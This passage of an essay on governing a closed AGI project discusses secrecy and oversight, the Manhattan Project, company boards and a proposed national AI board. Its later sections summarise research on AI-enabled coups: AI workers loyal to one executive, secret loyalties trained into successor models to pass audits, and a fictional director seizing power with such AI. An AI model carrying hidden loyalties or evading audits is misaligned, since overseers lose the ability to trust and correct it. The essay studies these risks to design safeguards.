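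The test depends on real consent, which governments can easily replace with a guess. Mokrosinska suggests that Thompson's case for secrecy relies implicitly on what citizens would agree to if asked. The leaders of a secret project could easily persuade themselves that everyone would agree with them. In *AGI and Democracy*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal argue that the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all, a choice companies have so far made themselves.

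#### Overseers who know what they are told

The political theorist Rahul Sagar is much more pessimistic. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), he objects that even explaining why something is secret can give it away. The clearest case is a "black" secret, whose existence the government will neither confirm nor deny. The government itself decides how much harm an explanation would do, so it can always avoid giving one. For decades American governments refused to publish even the total budget of the intelligence agencies.

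The existence of a large AGI project would be hard to keep secret. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted on this agreed that the project's energy use would make it impossible to hide from adversaries. China would know about it from the start, so a government that denied its existence would mainly be deceiving its own public. However, people can know about a large data centre without knowing what the AI inside it can do, and a company could train an AGI in a building that everyone already knew about.

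An alternative to telling the public is to tell judges and legislators, who can keep the details secret. Sagar thinks the same problem would recur, because the executive controls the information and can decide what its overseers learn. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee first heard about President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the news. One of them, Ron Wyden, regularly said of it, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security.

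Even well-informed overseers may abuse their position. Members of a secret committee can't go to the press, as members of an ordinary one can, so they have to accept the majority's decision. The majority may help hide the president's mistakes if it belongs to his party, or use the secrets against him if it belongs to the other party. In his later book, *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar considers giving a small group in Congress access to everything. He rejects the idea, according to the Claremont Review of Books, because the public would then have to worry about the group's members.

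Overseers are still useful, because an abuse that needs two dishonest groups is less likely than one that needs only one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a project's leaders will abuse their power, and a 20% chance that an overseer who sees the abuse will go along with it. If the overseer always sees it, the chance of an unchecked abuse falls from 10% to 2%. If the leaders can hide half of all abuses, it falls only to 6%. If the overseer sees everything but belongs to the leaders' party and would go along with them 80% of the time, it falls only to 8%. Independent access and independent appointment therefore both matter.

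Sagar also considers the option of judging officials later, once secrecy is no longer necessary. But the executive decides when that is, and officials can destroy documents, as some did in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. He adds that democracies often learn from their mistakes too late. This would be a much more serious problem with AGI than with most secrets.

### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

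The Manhattan Project is the obvious test of these ideas because it was enormous, secret and run by a democracy. Few elected officials knew about it, and those who did found out haphazardly.

In late 1941 a small Top Policy Group was responsible for broad decisions about uranium. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it consisted of Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. But when Harry Truman replaced Wallace as vice president in January 1945, nobody told him about the bomb.

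As a senator, Truman ran a committee that investigated wasteful war spending, and he asked Secretary of War Henry Stimson what the Manhattan Project was. Stimson replied that it was secret, and Truman gave up, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Truman took legal command of the project when he became president on 12 April 1945, but for almost two weeks he knew far less about it than the people under him. Stimson mentioned the subject soon after Truman took office, but did not ask for a proper talk about "a highly secret matter" until 24 April, in a letter. He and General Groves fully briefed Truman the next day, just over three months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

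#### Hiding the money

Congress knew even less. The administration first paid for the work with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In 1944 it needed more, and congressional leaders hid $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight lawmakers in the 531-seat Congress knew, as Catie Edmondson of the New York Times explained in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The rest could vote on the money without knowing what it would buy. One senator was invited to a secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going.

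By February 1945 some members of Congress had become suspicious. Robert Patterson (1945), then under secretary, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that he had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee didn't object. But Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who liked to inspect military sites for waste, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him roughly how much had been spent on land, housing and roads, and expected this to satisfy him for the time being.

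Engel had leverage because the House was about to debate the funding and the department didn't want a public row. But he didn't know enough to ask the important question. He asked about waste, so Patterson could limit his answer to that. Patterson even told Engel and two colleagues that he didn't know the nature of the project himself.

The few lawmakers who did know were a risk. House Speaker Sam Rayburn later recalled seeing one of them talking to a reporter and looking guilty. The reporter had apparently learned the secret, and Rayburn persuaded him not to print it by appealing to his patriotism. Such an appeal might not work in peacetime, without censorship to support it. Still, lawmakers can't have been the main security problem, since the project carried out more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than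 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

#### Does the bomb justify the secrecy?

The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy by arguing that self-preservation is a democracy's most basic task. He thinks that if the country's survival depended on the bomb, the good results outweighed the loss of accountability.

Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, answers him in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). She accepts that secrecy may sometimes be necessary but doubts that necessity can authorize a government to keep secrets. Whatever the rule for suspending accountability in an emergency, an emergency that nobody foresaw will arise, and officials will then argue for a lower threshold. Her example is the British government's veto on releasing the Cabinet minutes about the invasion of Iraq. The veto power was meant for exceptional cases, and the Information Commissioner pointed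 out that the most important minutes would always be exceptional. An AGI project's most important decisions would always be exceptional too.

She uses the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justification and vindication. People can justify an act beforehand by giving reasons that permit it. An act that nobody could justify may still be vindicated if, all things considered, there turns out to be no reason to regret it. On this view, Americans might be glad that Roosevelt's officials hid the bomb from Congress, but the officials had no authority to do so, and their success doesn't give anyone else the authority to do the same.

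This matters for AGI because people often propose a new Manhattan Project as if the old one had settled the question. Later approval would also be less reliable evidence that an AGI project was justified, because nobody would be left to regret a project that destroyed the world, and the commanders of a successful one might have a great deal of influence over what everyone else thought of them.

### What changed in 1946

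The wartime leaders didn't expect to keep control forever. In the spring of 1945 Stimson asked Truman to appoint a group to advise on the bomb and postwar policy. He called it the "Interim Committee" because he thought Congress would probably want a permanent commission after the war, according to the Energy Department's history on OSTI.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project from the army to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. The act required the commission to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", so that members of Congress would not have to guess what to ask, as Engel had.

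The Act gave secrecy a much firmer legal basis, with severe penalties for disclosing "restricted data". The "born secret" doctrine, which Scher and colleagues cite in their draft treaty, originates in the Act. But Congress had debated the law in public, and the public knew that the bomb existed and who controlled it. This is close to Thompson's remedy, but it came only after Hiroshima had revealed the main secret.

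Sagar's doubts proved reasonable too. When officials argued in 1949 about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, the Joint Committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed hard for it, while the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme. The committee was well informed but hardly a neutral check on building more powerful weapons. Most of the argument took place in secret. The public learned of the work partly because another committee member, Senator Edwin Johnson, blurted out on television what the scientists were trying to build, though not how.

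An AGI project could adopt the 1946 arrangement, but waiting until after it succeeded to do so would be unsafe. Congress had a year after Hiroshima to design its institutions, while the United States was the only country with the bomb. An AGI project might have no such pause between success and its most important decisions. Harris and Harris therefore want the chain of command in place before it is needed.

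### Who can overrule whom

No country has yet built an AGI equivalent of the 1946 system. The table compares two companies, the current American framework and a proposal for a national project.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the technical leaders | Who can overrule or replace those people | Role of elected officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in November 2023 | The nonprofit's board, on paper | In practice, staff and investors who could leave | None inside the company |
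| Anthropic from late 2026 | The board | A trust that elects most of the directors | None inside the company |
| US framework of 2026 | The administration, when a company wants to release a model | Courts or Congress, if they know enough to act | The president's officials run it |
| Proposed national project | An expert board or the president | Congress, by changing the law | Congress sets the board's powers |

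#### Company boards and trusts

In November 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI and owed its main duty to humanity, ahead of investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

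This episode illustrates Yudkowsky's distinction between legal and "pragmatic" control. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could take the company's expertise elsewhere, which would have had much the same effect as erasing the disks. Lazar and Pascal take the crisis as evidence that once people have invested tens of billions of dollars, the money determines the agenda whatever the corporate structure. This is plausible, but the board also weakened its own position by explaining so little, because an overseer who wants support against a popular leader has to give people reasons.

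The board also faced the information problem that Sagar describes. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the new board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed.

Anthropic has tried to make its structure harder to overturn. Its October 2026 filing to go public gives a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, the power to elect a majority of the board. Fortune described the terms that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. On almost all other matters, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.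 They keep this power even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. It ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

This protects the company from investors who want it to release something dangerous, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted from trustworthy command. Giving away the equity would also weaken the founders' financial motive to take risks. But three founders would be enough to keep the special share in force, and the public has no say in choosing any of them. The trust checks the founders only if it is willing to elect directors who disagree with them. Its power has no end date, but the terms can be amended, so its strength also depends on who can amend them.

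Neither company can solve its democratic problem by choosing better directors. Lazar and Pascal argue that a company board can't represent the societies that AGI would transform. Companies can ask the public for advice, but they decide what to ask and whether to follow the advice. A board may usefully restrain the technical leaders, and a good one might do this better than a legislature, but the public doesn't control the board.

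#### The federal framework and its secrets

The US government gained more control over AI companies in 2026. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

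An elected president's officials can overrule the leaders of an AI company, whatever its trust or founders think. This is a serious failure by Yudkowsky's standard, since he ruled out answering directly to Trump even at the lowest level. It looks like progress by an ordinary democratic standard, because voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's trustees.

The framework is less progress than it seems. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Some secrecy about test results is easy to defend, since a list of a model's most dangerous abilities could help people misuse it. But knowing the rules for deciding which models to hold back wouldn't help a thief build an AGI, and without them nobody outside can tell whether the government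 withdrew a model for being dangerous or out of dislike for the company. The framework fails Gutmann and Thompson's test because the public knows that a policy exists but can't judge it.

The framework also counts its 30 days back from a release date. A company that used its AGI only internally, as Yudkowsky's project would, might never set one. The administration could use other powers against such a company, but it would first have to find out what the company had.

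#### A national project with a board

A government that ran the project itself could act before a release. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for such a project gives the main decisions to a civilian-led board of technical experts. Congress would authorise the board to approve or forbid each larger training run and the use of new models for specified kinds of research. Technical teams would have to present a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough, and could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

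This is much stronger than the wartime precedent. The Interim Committee only advised the president, and the four physicists who advised the committee weren't full members. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them with Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, hers could give binding orders.

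The party limit and the supermajority work well together. On a board of five, a simple majority needs three votes, so a party with three seats could approve a dangerous training run alone. A two-thirds majority needs four, so at least one member from outside that party would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the board or the supermajority, and both would matter a great deal.

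The president could order an immediate halt to training but couldn't order the project past one of the board's checkpoints, so either the president or the board could stop the work without the other's agreement. This keeps the reasonable part of Yudkowsky's erasure clause, which is that technically competent people can block a reckless superior. Here, a public law would give them that power, and they wouldn't have to destroy anything to use it. The data centre would have no connection to outside networks, so the president would have to pass the order to a designated person inside. If that person refused, the president would have legal control without practical control, a split that also occurred at OpenAI.

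The board's independence would depend on how easily the president could dismiss its members. Hastings-Woodhouse also models appointments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. A president who could do this to an AGI board could replace the members who voted against him, though the Senate might resist.

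The board would also need its own sources of information. Dozens of people in government and the AI companies told Harris and Harris that companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. Harris and Harris want a national project's overseers to talk constantly and directly with its researchers. This would address Sagar's doubt about dependence better than more reports from the leadership would, although more people would then know the project's secrets. Harris and Harris accept that oversight takes time and weakens security, but they think nobody could fix an excessive concentration of power afterwards.

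One proposal is to borrow from the command of nuclear weapons, which also has to balance speed, security and democratic control. In some circumstances military commanders can launch without waiting for the president, under additional checks. An AGI project could similarly let operators make a few defined urgent decisions themselves and send the rest to somebody more accountable. The comparison is limited, though, because someone in charge of a nuclear weapon decides roughly where to aim it and whether to launch, while someone in charge of an AGI can ask it for almost anything. A rule that two people must approve each major order would therefore need a definition of "major" that covered requests nobody had thought of.

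Hastings-Woodhouse's board wouldn't settle this, because she limits it to technical safety, partly to avoid giving five or so experts too much power. The board could decide whether a model was safe to train, but the wider policy establishment would decide how to use it against an adversary. She says that the concentration of power in such a project is beyond the scope of her proposal. The limit is sensible, but it leaves the president and a few officials in charge of the decisions that Yudkowsky thought no existing government was fit to make. Congress could require a separate vote before the project used its AGI outside the laboratory, and have a Joint Committee follow the work from the beginning. For this to work, the members would have to understand what they were voting on, and the president would have to be willing to wait for the vote.

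## A long lead, exclusive access and seizure of power

A president who wouldn't wait for the vote, or a project director who wouldn't leave office, would normally need soldiers to hold the buildings and officials to keep the state running, and any of them could refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this limit. Forethought, a research institute that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, published the fullest account of the danger, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

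A small force can carry out a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson explained that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince each unit that the others have already joined. He thought 10% of a robot army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Keeping power can be harder. Officers who seized power in Ghana eventually returned it to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. Future plotters could use AI to do the work of people who would not cooperate with them.

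Forethought names three risk factors: AI staff loyal to one leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. Parts of Yudkowsky's list would make all three worse.

### AI staff loyal to one leader

Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but the managers argue successfully that these would slow the work. The AI will therefore obey legal but sinister orders, such as one to make its successor secretly loyal to the chief executive. This could happen without anyone planning a coup at the start, since the managers may only want a productive workforce.

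Yudkowsky's demand for screened staff pushes a project in the same direction. He wants everyone to pass a security check and agree with the secrecy policy, and an AI worker could meet these requirements better than most people. It has no family for a spy to threaten, and it can't resign and join a rival. A director who trusted the AI could replace half of the researchers and truthfully report that security had improved, but the project would also lose half of the people who might refuse an order.

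Skill at alignment doesn't solve this problem, because an AI can reliably do what a very small group wants. If the plotters' AI is misaligned and they don't realise it, they may stage a successful coup and then lose power to the AI. To protect against a bad small group, Yudkowsky relies on the criterion of common good commitment, which he wanted the whole command to share. He said that "a fragile political balance" between morally humble commanders and others wasn't enough. Someone worried about coups might still want such a balance, because it gives some protection if a humble commander becomes less humble.

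### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI, to serve one person or group. In Forethought's main scenario, a chief executive tells obedient AI workers to build one into the next generation of AI. Those AIs build the same loyalty into their successors. Eventually the armed forces buy a system that passes their tests but is still loyal to the executive.

Closure makes a secret loyalty easier to hide. Forethought wants auditors to look for one by examining the model's internals, its training data, and the training code and its change history, all of which an adequate project would guard. The project's long lead would also make the audit harder, because auditors would have to search a very advanced AI with weaker tools than its makers had.

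Davidson sees serious obstacles for the plotter, though. AI personalities are still somewhat haphazard, so it would be hard to plant a loyalty that nobody noticed. Even if nobody noticed at first, somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy, or find the training records. An executive might decide that the risk of getting caught was too high until superintelligent AI could help with the plan. This deterrent depends on evidence surviving somewhere the executive can't reach, and a closed project has fewer such places.

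Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested another deterrent. An executive who had made an AI that could hide its loyalties should worry that it was hiding different ones from him. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could teach the AI to pass outsiders' tests and keep better tests that the AI had never seen. But he agreed that an executive who feared misalignment would hesitate to deploy the AI in the military quickly, which a coup would probably require. The leaders of a project with Yudkowsky's alignment mindset would fear misalignment a great deal.

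### Exclusive access and the single veto point

Forethought expects access to the strongest AI to narrow in two ways. There may be fewer leading projects because training gets more expensive, the first company to automate its research pulls ahead, or a government merges them. Within a project, ordinary staff may lose access to dangerous abilities while the chief executive or the president demands an exception. In the extreme case, one person would direct all of a company's AI workers. Forethought estimates that a company could run millions or billions of them by 2030 if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain.

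Yudkowsky's resources criterion practically guarantees the first kind of narrowing, since it requires a two-year lead over everyone else. Such a lead matters more when progress is fast. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026, two years would bring as much progress as four years did before. Yudkowsky also wanted the lead to last. At his "excellent" level, there is a single major project, and much of the research community considers it unwise to compete with it.

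Yudkowsky's single veto point goes further, because all superhuman science and engineering would need the permission of one command. He thought the operators of the first AGI would have to stop other projects from building a superintelligence, but that their AGI couldn't watch those projects discreetly and leave them free to do useful work. The supervision would be so heavy that, if the operators approved of a new use of AGI, running the task on their own system would be simpler and safer. He thought the single veto point would remain even if other people had AGI, because somebody would still have to monitor them and be able to stop them.

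Forethought strongly recommends against letting one actor have exclusive access to a dangerous capability. Yudkowsky thought something like this was unavoidable and focused on who should have it. A middle position is possible, because an authority could stop everyone else from building superintelligence and still need several outsiders' approval before giving its own AGI a major task. Yudkowsky's argument supports giving an authority the power to stop others much better than it supports leaving its use of its own AGI unchecked.

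One of Forethought's stories combines all three risk factors. The US government puts AGI development under a single authority led by Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, so he follows the advice of an AI that only he can use and makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

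The story is fiction, so it can't show how likely any of this is. But Reeves distrusts the government's command, much as Yudkowsky did, and may well think he is preventing a disaster, so screening for good intentions might not have kept him out.

### Security against the people in charge

Strong security can also make it harder to seize power, if it applies to the project's leaders. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat because they may have, or be able to demand, permission to do almost anything. It suggests that anyone using a model without safeguards should have to go through a system that records their requests or get several people's approval. Different teams should control different stages of development, and more than one person should review all the code. The project could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store copies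 of it in several safe places, so that people could later check whether anyone had altered the model.

Silos within a project can even make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in an AI. Davidson pointed out that a team trying to do this would want to see the code for the tests, so that it could train the AI to pass them. If the testers keep their code to themselves, the plotters have to recruit them too. But the same secrecy could stop an honest engineer from noticing a problem, so a project would need someone independent who could see both the training and the testing.

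Yudkowsky designed his opsec measures to stop thieves, and he doesn't say what a guard in the server room should do if the director asks to enter alone at night. A rule that nobody enters alone would barely reduce the project's secrecy. But it would conflict with his wish to give the technical lead effectively unlimited political capital, since a lead with that much influence could probably get the rule changed.

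Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader might remove the safeguards, and that many of them would slow research or create legal risks. It still expects them to help, because a government can't unilaterally change the terms of service for the AI it buys, other powerful people may defend safeguards that protect them, and many would-be plotters may be opportunists who would act only if power were already easy to seize. The last point is plausible, but it is little reassurance about someone like Reeves, who created his own opportunity.

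### Porter and Bensinger on the people who would hold the power

In 2022, Mitchell Porter and Rob Bensinger argued about this in the comments on Yudkowsky's document, while discussing what a careful project should do between building the first AGI and learning how to build one that humanity could trust with everything. Yudkowsky's example was to use the AGI to melt the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said this example had roughly the right power and he could deny planning to carry it out, but it wasn't the best option.

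Porter thought the plan amounted to setting up a "benevolent interim regime" with a monopoly on AGI, which would require flawed people to wield such power for a long time without ruining things. He doubted that this could be stable even if the NSA or the UN Security Council were in charge. He expected people to find ways to compute without GPUs. Those in control of the AGI would also be strongly tempted to use it for purposes unrelated to stopping dangerous AI, and they would become "a kind of world government".

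Bensinger agreed that there were "serious risks and moral hazards", whether a company, a government or several governments ran the AGI. But he thought it was better to tackle those risks than for humanity "to just give up and die", and said he hadn't heard a plausible alternative for dealing with the spread of AGI. He also objected to the phrase "taking over the world", arguing that past conquerors weren't preventing everybody's death and fought over scarce things, whereas AGI could give everyone more than enough. He added that the people in control would be following a plan designed to keep their own values from counting more than anyone else's, and might hold a long debate with the rest of the world before making any permanent decision.

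If Yudkowsky was right about extinction, preventing everybody's death would set this case apart from earlier conquests. The plan to share influence is much less reassuring, because it is only a promise. Interim rulers have often promised to give up power, and the people running this project would have fewer practical reasons than most to keep their word. Bensinger replied to Porter's point about temptation that he was also pessimistic about any group inclined to give in to it, but that leaves the problem of identifying those groups.

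Porter's alternative was to work out the theory of coherent extrapolated volition before anyone built AGI and publish it widely, so that whoever built AGI first would know what to do. Bensinger thought this would take decades of experience with working AGI, though fast AI might shorten that. He added that Porter's plan also put one AI in control of the world's direction and left less time to check that direction. Yudkowsky agreed that it was far too hard for a first attempt.

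Bensinger eventually suggested that he and Porter disagreed mainly about how hard that theory was. Porter still thought a scheme to stop the world was implausible. MIRI has since abandoned the plan, though not because it came to share Porter's fear of the people in control.

The "better than extinction" defence also works only if extinction is the likely alternative, and Yudkowsky himself thought that an aligned AGI under a bad enough command could be worse than extinction.

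### Intending to stop everyone else

People around MIRI use the term "pivotal act" for a drastic step that ends the danger, such as melting the GPUs. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a project could do harm merely by intending to shut down its rivals by force, years before it was able to.

Such a project would have to hire people who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as opponents. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it. A new employee who disagreed with the plan might look like a future traitor, so colleagues would trust each other less as the project grew. Once the project had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence. Rival companies would learn of the plan from employees who left. They would then fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would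 race harder and take more risks.

The operationally adequate project's stated aim is to build the least capable AGI that can prevent the next project from destroying the world. Prevention needn't involve force, but rivals can't see inside a closed project, so they might assume it plans to use force.

Critch accepted that AGI could cause extinction and that, if the world allowed other projects to continue, one of them would probably cause it eventually. He denied that the first project had to shut the others down itself. He thought it could instead show its most alarming systems to influential outsiders and help them regulate AI. He also thought humanity should develop ways to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers weren't the ones planning to do it.

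John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world hasn't banned this work, despite frightening demonstrations of it and many ideas for regulating it. A ban on dangerous AI should be harder to achieve, because everyone understands what a plague is and there is no giant economic incentive to make one.

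Wentworth also thought Critch had left out the main comparison, between a lone project and an attempt to get all the major governments to act together. Even if hostile intentions do harm, he thought the lone project was more likely to succeed by "multiple orders of magnitude", but he gave no calculation. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act separately from the years of fear and panic that would lead up to it.

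About a year later, Wentworth conceded that events had counted somewhat against him, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work. In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This further supports Critch, because it shows that a government can restrain a leading company without anyone attacking its hardware. But only one government acted, for less than three weeks, on a company within its reach, and the joint action by major powers that Wentworth doubted still hasn't happened.

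In a follow-up, Critch proposed spreading the work of ending the danger across many institutions and states. One example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI. Yudkowsky reasonably asked who would control these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Even a system with thousands of parts in many countries could have a single veto point if one body decided what counted as rogue.

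Another commenter worried that every additional hurdle slows the projects that respect it, which are the ones most likely to be careful. They compared this to American regulators' early ban on COVID-19 tests, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed more harm from the disease. Adding overseers to an AGI project could likewise cause harm through delay, as well as through leaks.

### Adding the risk of a leak to the risk of a seizure

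Forethought argues that giving a dangerous capability to one actor creates a very high risk of a coup, and that giving it to everyone lets terrorists and hostile states use it. It therefore wants several trusted bodies to have access to the most dangerous capabilities and to monitor each other's use of them.

The table illustrates this choice with invented numbers. The first three rows show different designs, and the last shows the third design with worse security.

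| Who holds the AGI | Chance of a ruinous leak | Chance of a seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people, loosely | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| One closed holder | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Several holders who oversee one another | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Several holders, with worse security | 17% | 3% | 20% |

With a 7% chance of a leak, several holders are clearly the best choice. If that chance rises to 17%, the single closed holder becomes safer, by 15% to 20%. The two are equal when the shared design's leak risk is 12%. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, because both disasters could happen. If they were independent, the closed holder's total would be 14.5%.)

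The risk of a leak depends heavily on what the holders share. If three holders each kept a copy of the weights, and each copy had the closed holder's 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 14%. That is too high for the shared design to be the better choice. If there were only one copy, and the other holders could use it under supervision or block its use, most of this extra risk would disappear.

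The right amount of sharing also depends on the capability. Forethought would keep military capabilities away from the public but have several government bodies oversee them. It would give hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems, and AI research capabilities to employees and auditors. It would usually share strategic advice widely, since a monopoly on good advice could help someone take power and the public could do much less damage with such advice.

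The totals count a leak and a seizure of power as equally bad, which many people would dispute. If a leak is more than 3.5 times as bad as a seizure, the closed holder is better even when the shared design's leak risk is only 7%. Someone who expects a leak to kill everyone, and a seizure to produce an ordinary dictatorship, could easily accept that ratio. Yudkowsky would first have to know who the dictator would be, because he thought some outcomes were worse than extinction.

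### One Western project or several

An adequate project could get its lead by outcompeting its rivals or by merging with them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the second route. It concludes, very tentatively, that centralising Western AGI development would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. By combining the West's computing power, it might gain a larger lead over China and be able to pause at the most dangerous stage. It would also have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them, and probably the US government's best security.

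Each of these benefits could be small. Competing companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to look responsible by publishing safety research. China might respond to a merger with one of its own, and the American project might lose time to bureaucracy. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to support a pause. Spies would also attack a single project earlier and more seriously, and if it were very large, they would have more employees and buildings to target.

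Forethought is more confident about the concentration of power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems fairly soon, which gives the public access to them, whereas a monopoly can wait. The president's attention is also limited, so a single project would probably work much more closely with the White House than each of several would, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The coup report adds that if one project is far ahead, nobody else knows enough to check its AI for secret loyalties, and any AI the project uses for the check might share them. Several equally advanced projects could use their systems to monitor one another's.

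A government could write checks and balances into a single project's rules. Forethought replies that competition constrains companies because they need to survive, while a project that already had enormous power could ignore its rules. Forethought said it hadn't seen a plan that came close to being robust enough to prevent this.

Two of their assumptions favour several projects. They put the chance of disaster from misalignment below 10%, and they believe the US government could secure several projects at once, though they aren't security experts. Yudkowsky would reject the first assumption. If such a disaster is much more likely than they think, a race does more damage and the ability to pause matters more. If the second assumption is wrong, several projects would fit the last row of the table.

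Forethought thinks that having a good version of either arrangement probably matters more than the number of projects. A central project might do only the initial training and safety testing, and then have to share nearly state-of-the-art models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue but need a central body's approval to train much stronger systems. Each company could then keep its research closed, although the central body would itself hold a veto.

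The paper also suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would directly limit the lead, but it would also completely breach closure, and Yudkowsky would expect the buyers to learn a great deal about how to build the next model.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, takes no side on whether there should be one AGI project or several. He is more interested in who owns them. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy shares in them, and the host government regulates them but promises not to seize them. If there were only one company, foreign rivals such as China could buy in too, perhaps up to 20% per country.

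Bostrom hopes this would make everyone less desperate. A government that owned part of the leading company would share in its profits and have some say in its decisions, so it would have slightly less reason to race against or sabotage it. Rich and powerful investors at home would oppose nationalisation. The company and the government would each keep significant power, in "a kind of dual veto", and Bostrom thinks this would make an extreme concentration of power less likely than in a secret state project. He also trusts property law more than a new institution designed in a hurry.

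Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they held equal stakes in the project and no one else held any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model.

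Shares of profit are also a poor measure of control. His own example includes founder shares that carry 1,000 votes each. Anthropic moved towards open investment when it went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*), but its founders' special share can still outvote all other shareholders on almost everything. Investors can therefore get rich from AGI without being able to stop the people who run it. The dual veto provides no check if the company's leaders and the president want the same thing, as in Kokotajlo's scenario.

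Bostrom notes that companies may stay private partly to avoid the disclosure requirements, added scrutiny and whistleblower rules that come with a public listing. These make a company more accountable, but some disclosures could help its competitors. If AGI arrives quickly, he expects formal regulation to fall behind, so the result would depend more on the values and competence of the people in key positions. Yudkowsky wants a trustworthy command for a similar reason. Bostrom would respond by connecting the company closely to the government, perhaps with officials inside it or a board that monitors it continuously.

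To discourage the host government from seizing the company, Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, but this conflicts with strong opsec because it gives thieves more places to attack. He also suggests a safeguard that doesn't require other countries to hold copies of the AGI. Several countries could each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. No country could stop the project alone, but two thirds of them together could. Bostrom intended this to protect investors from the US government, but it could also stop a director who tried to seize power, as long as the director couldn't replace or bypass the hardware that checked the messages.

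## What secrecy does to the project's own safety work

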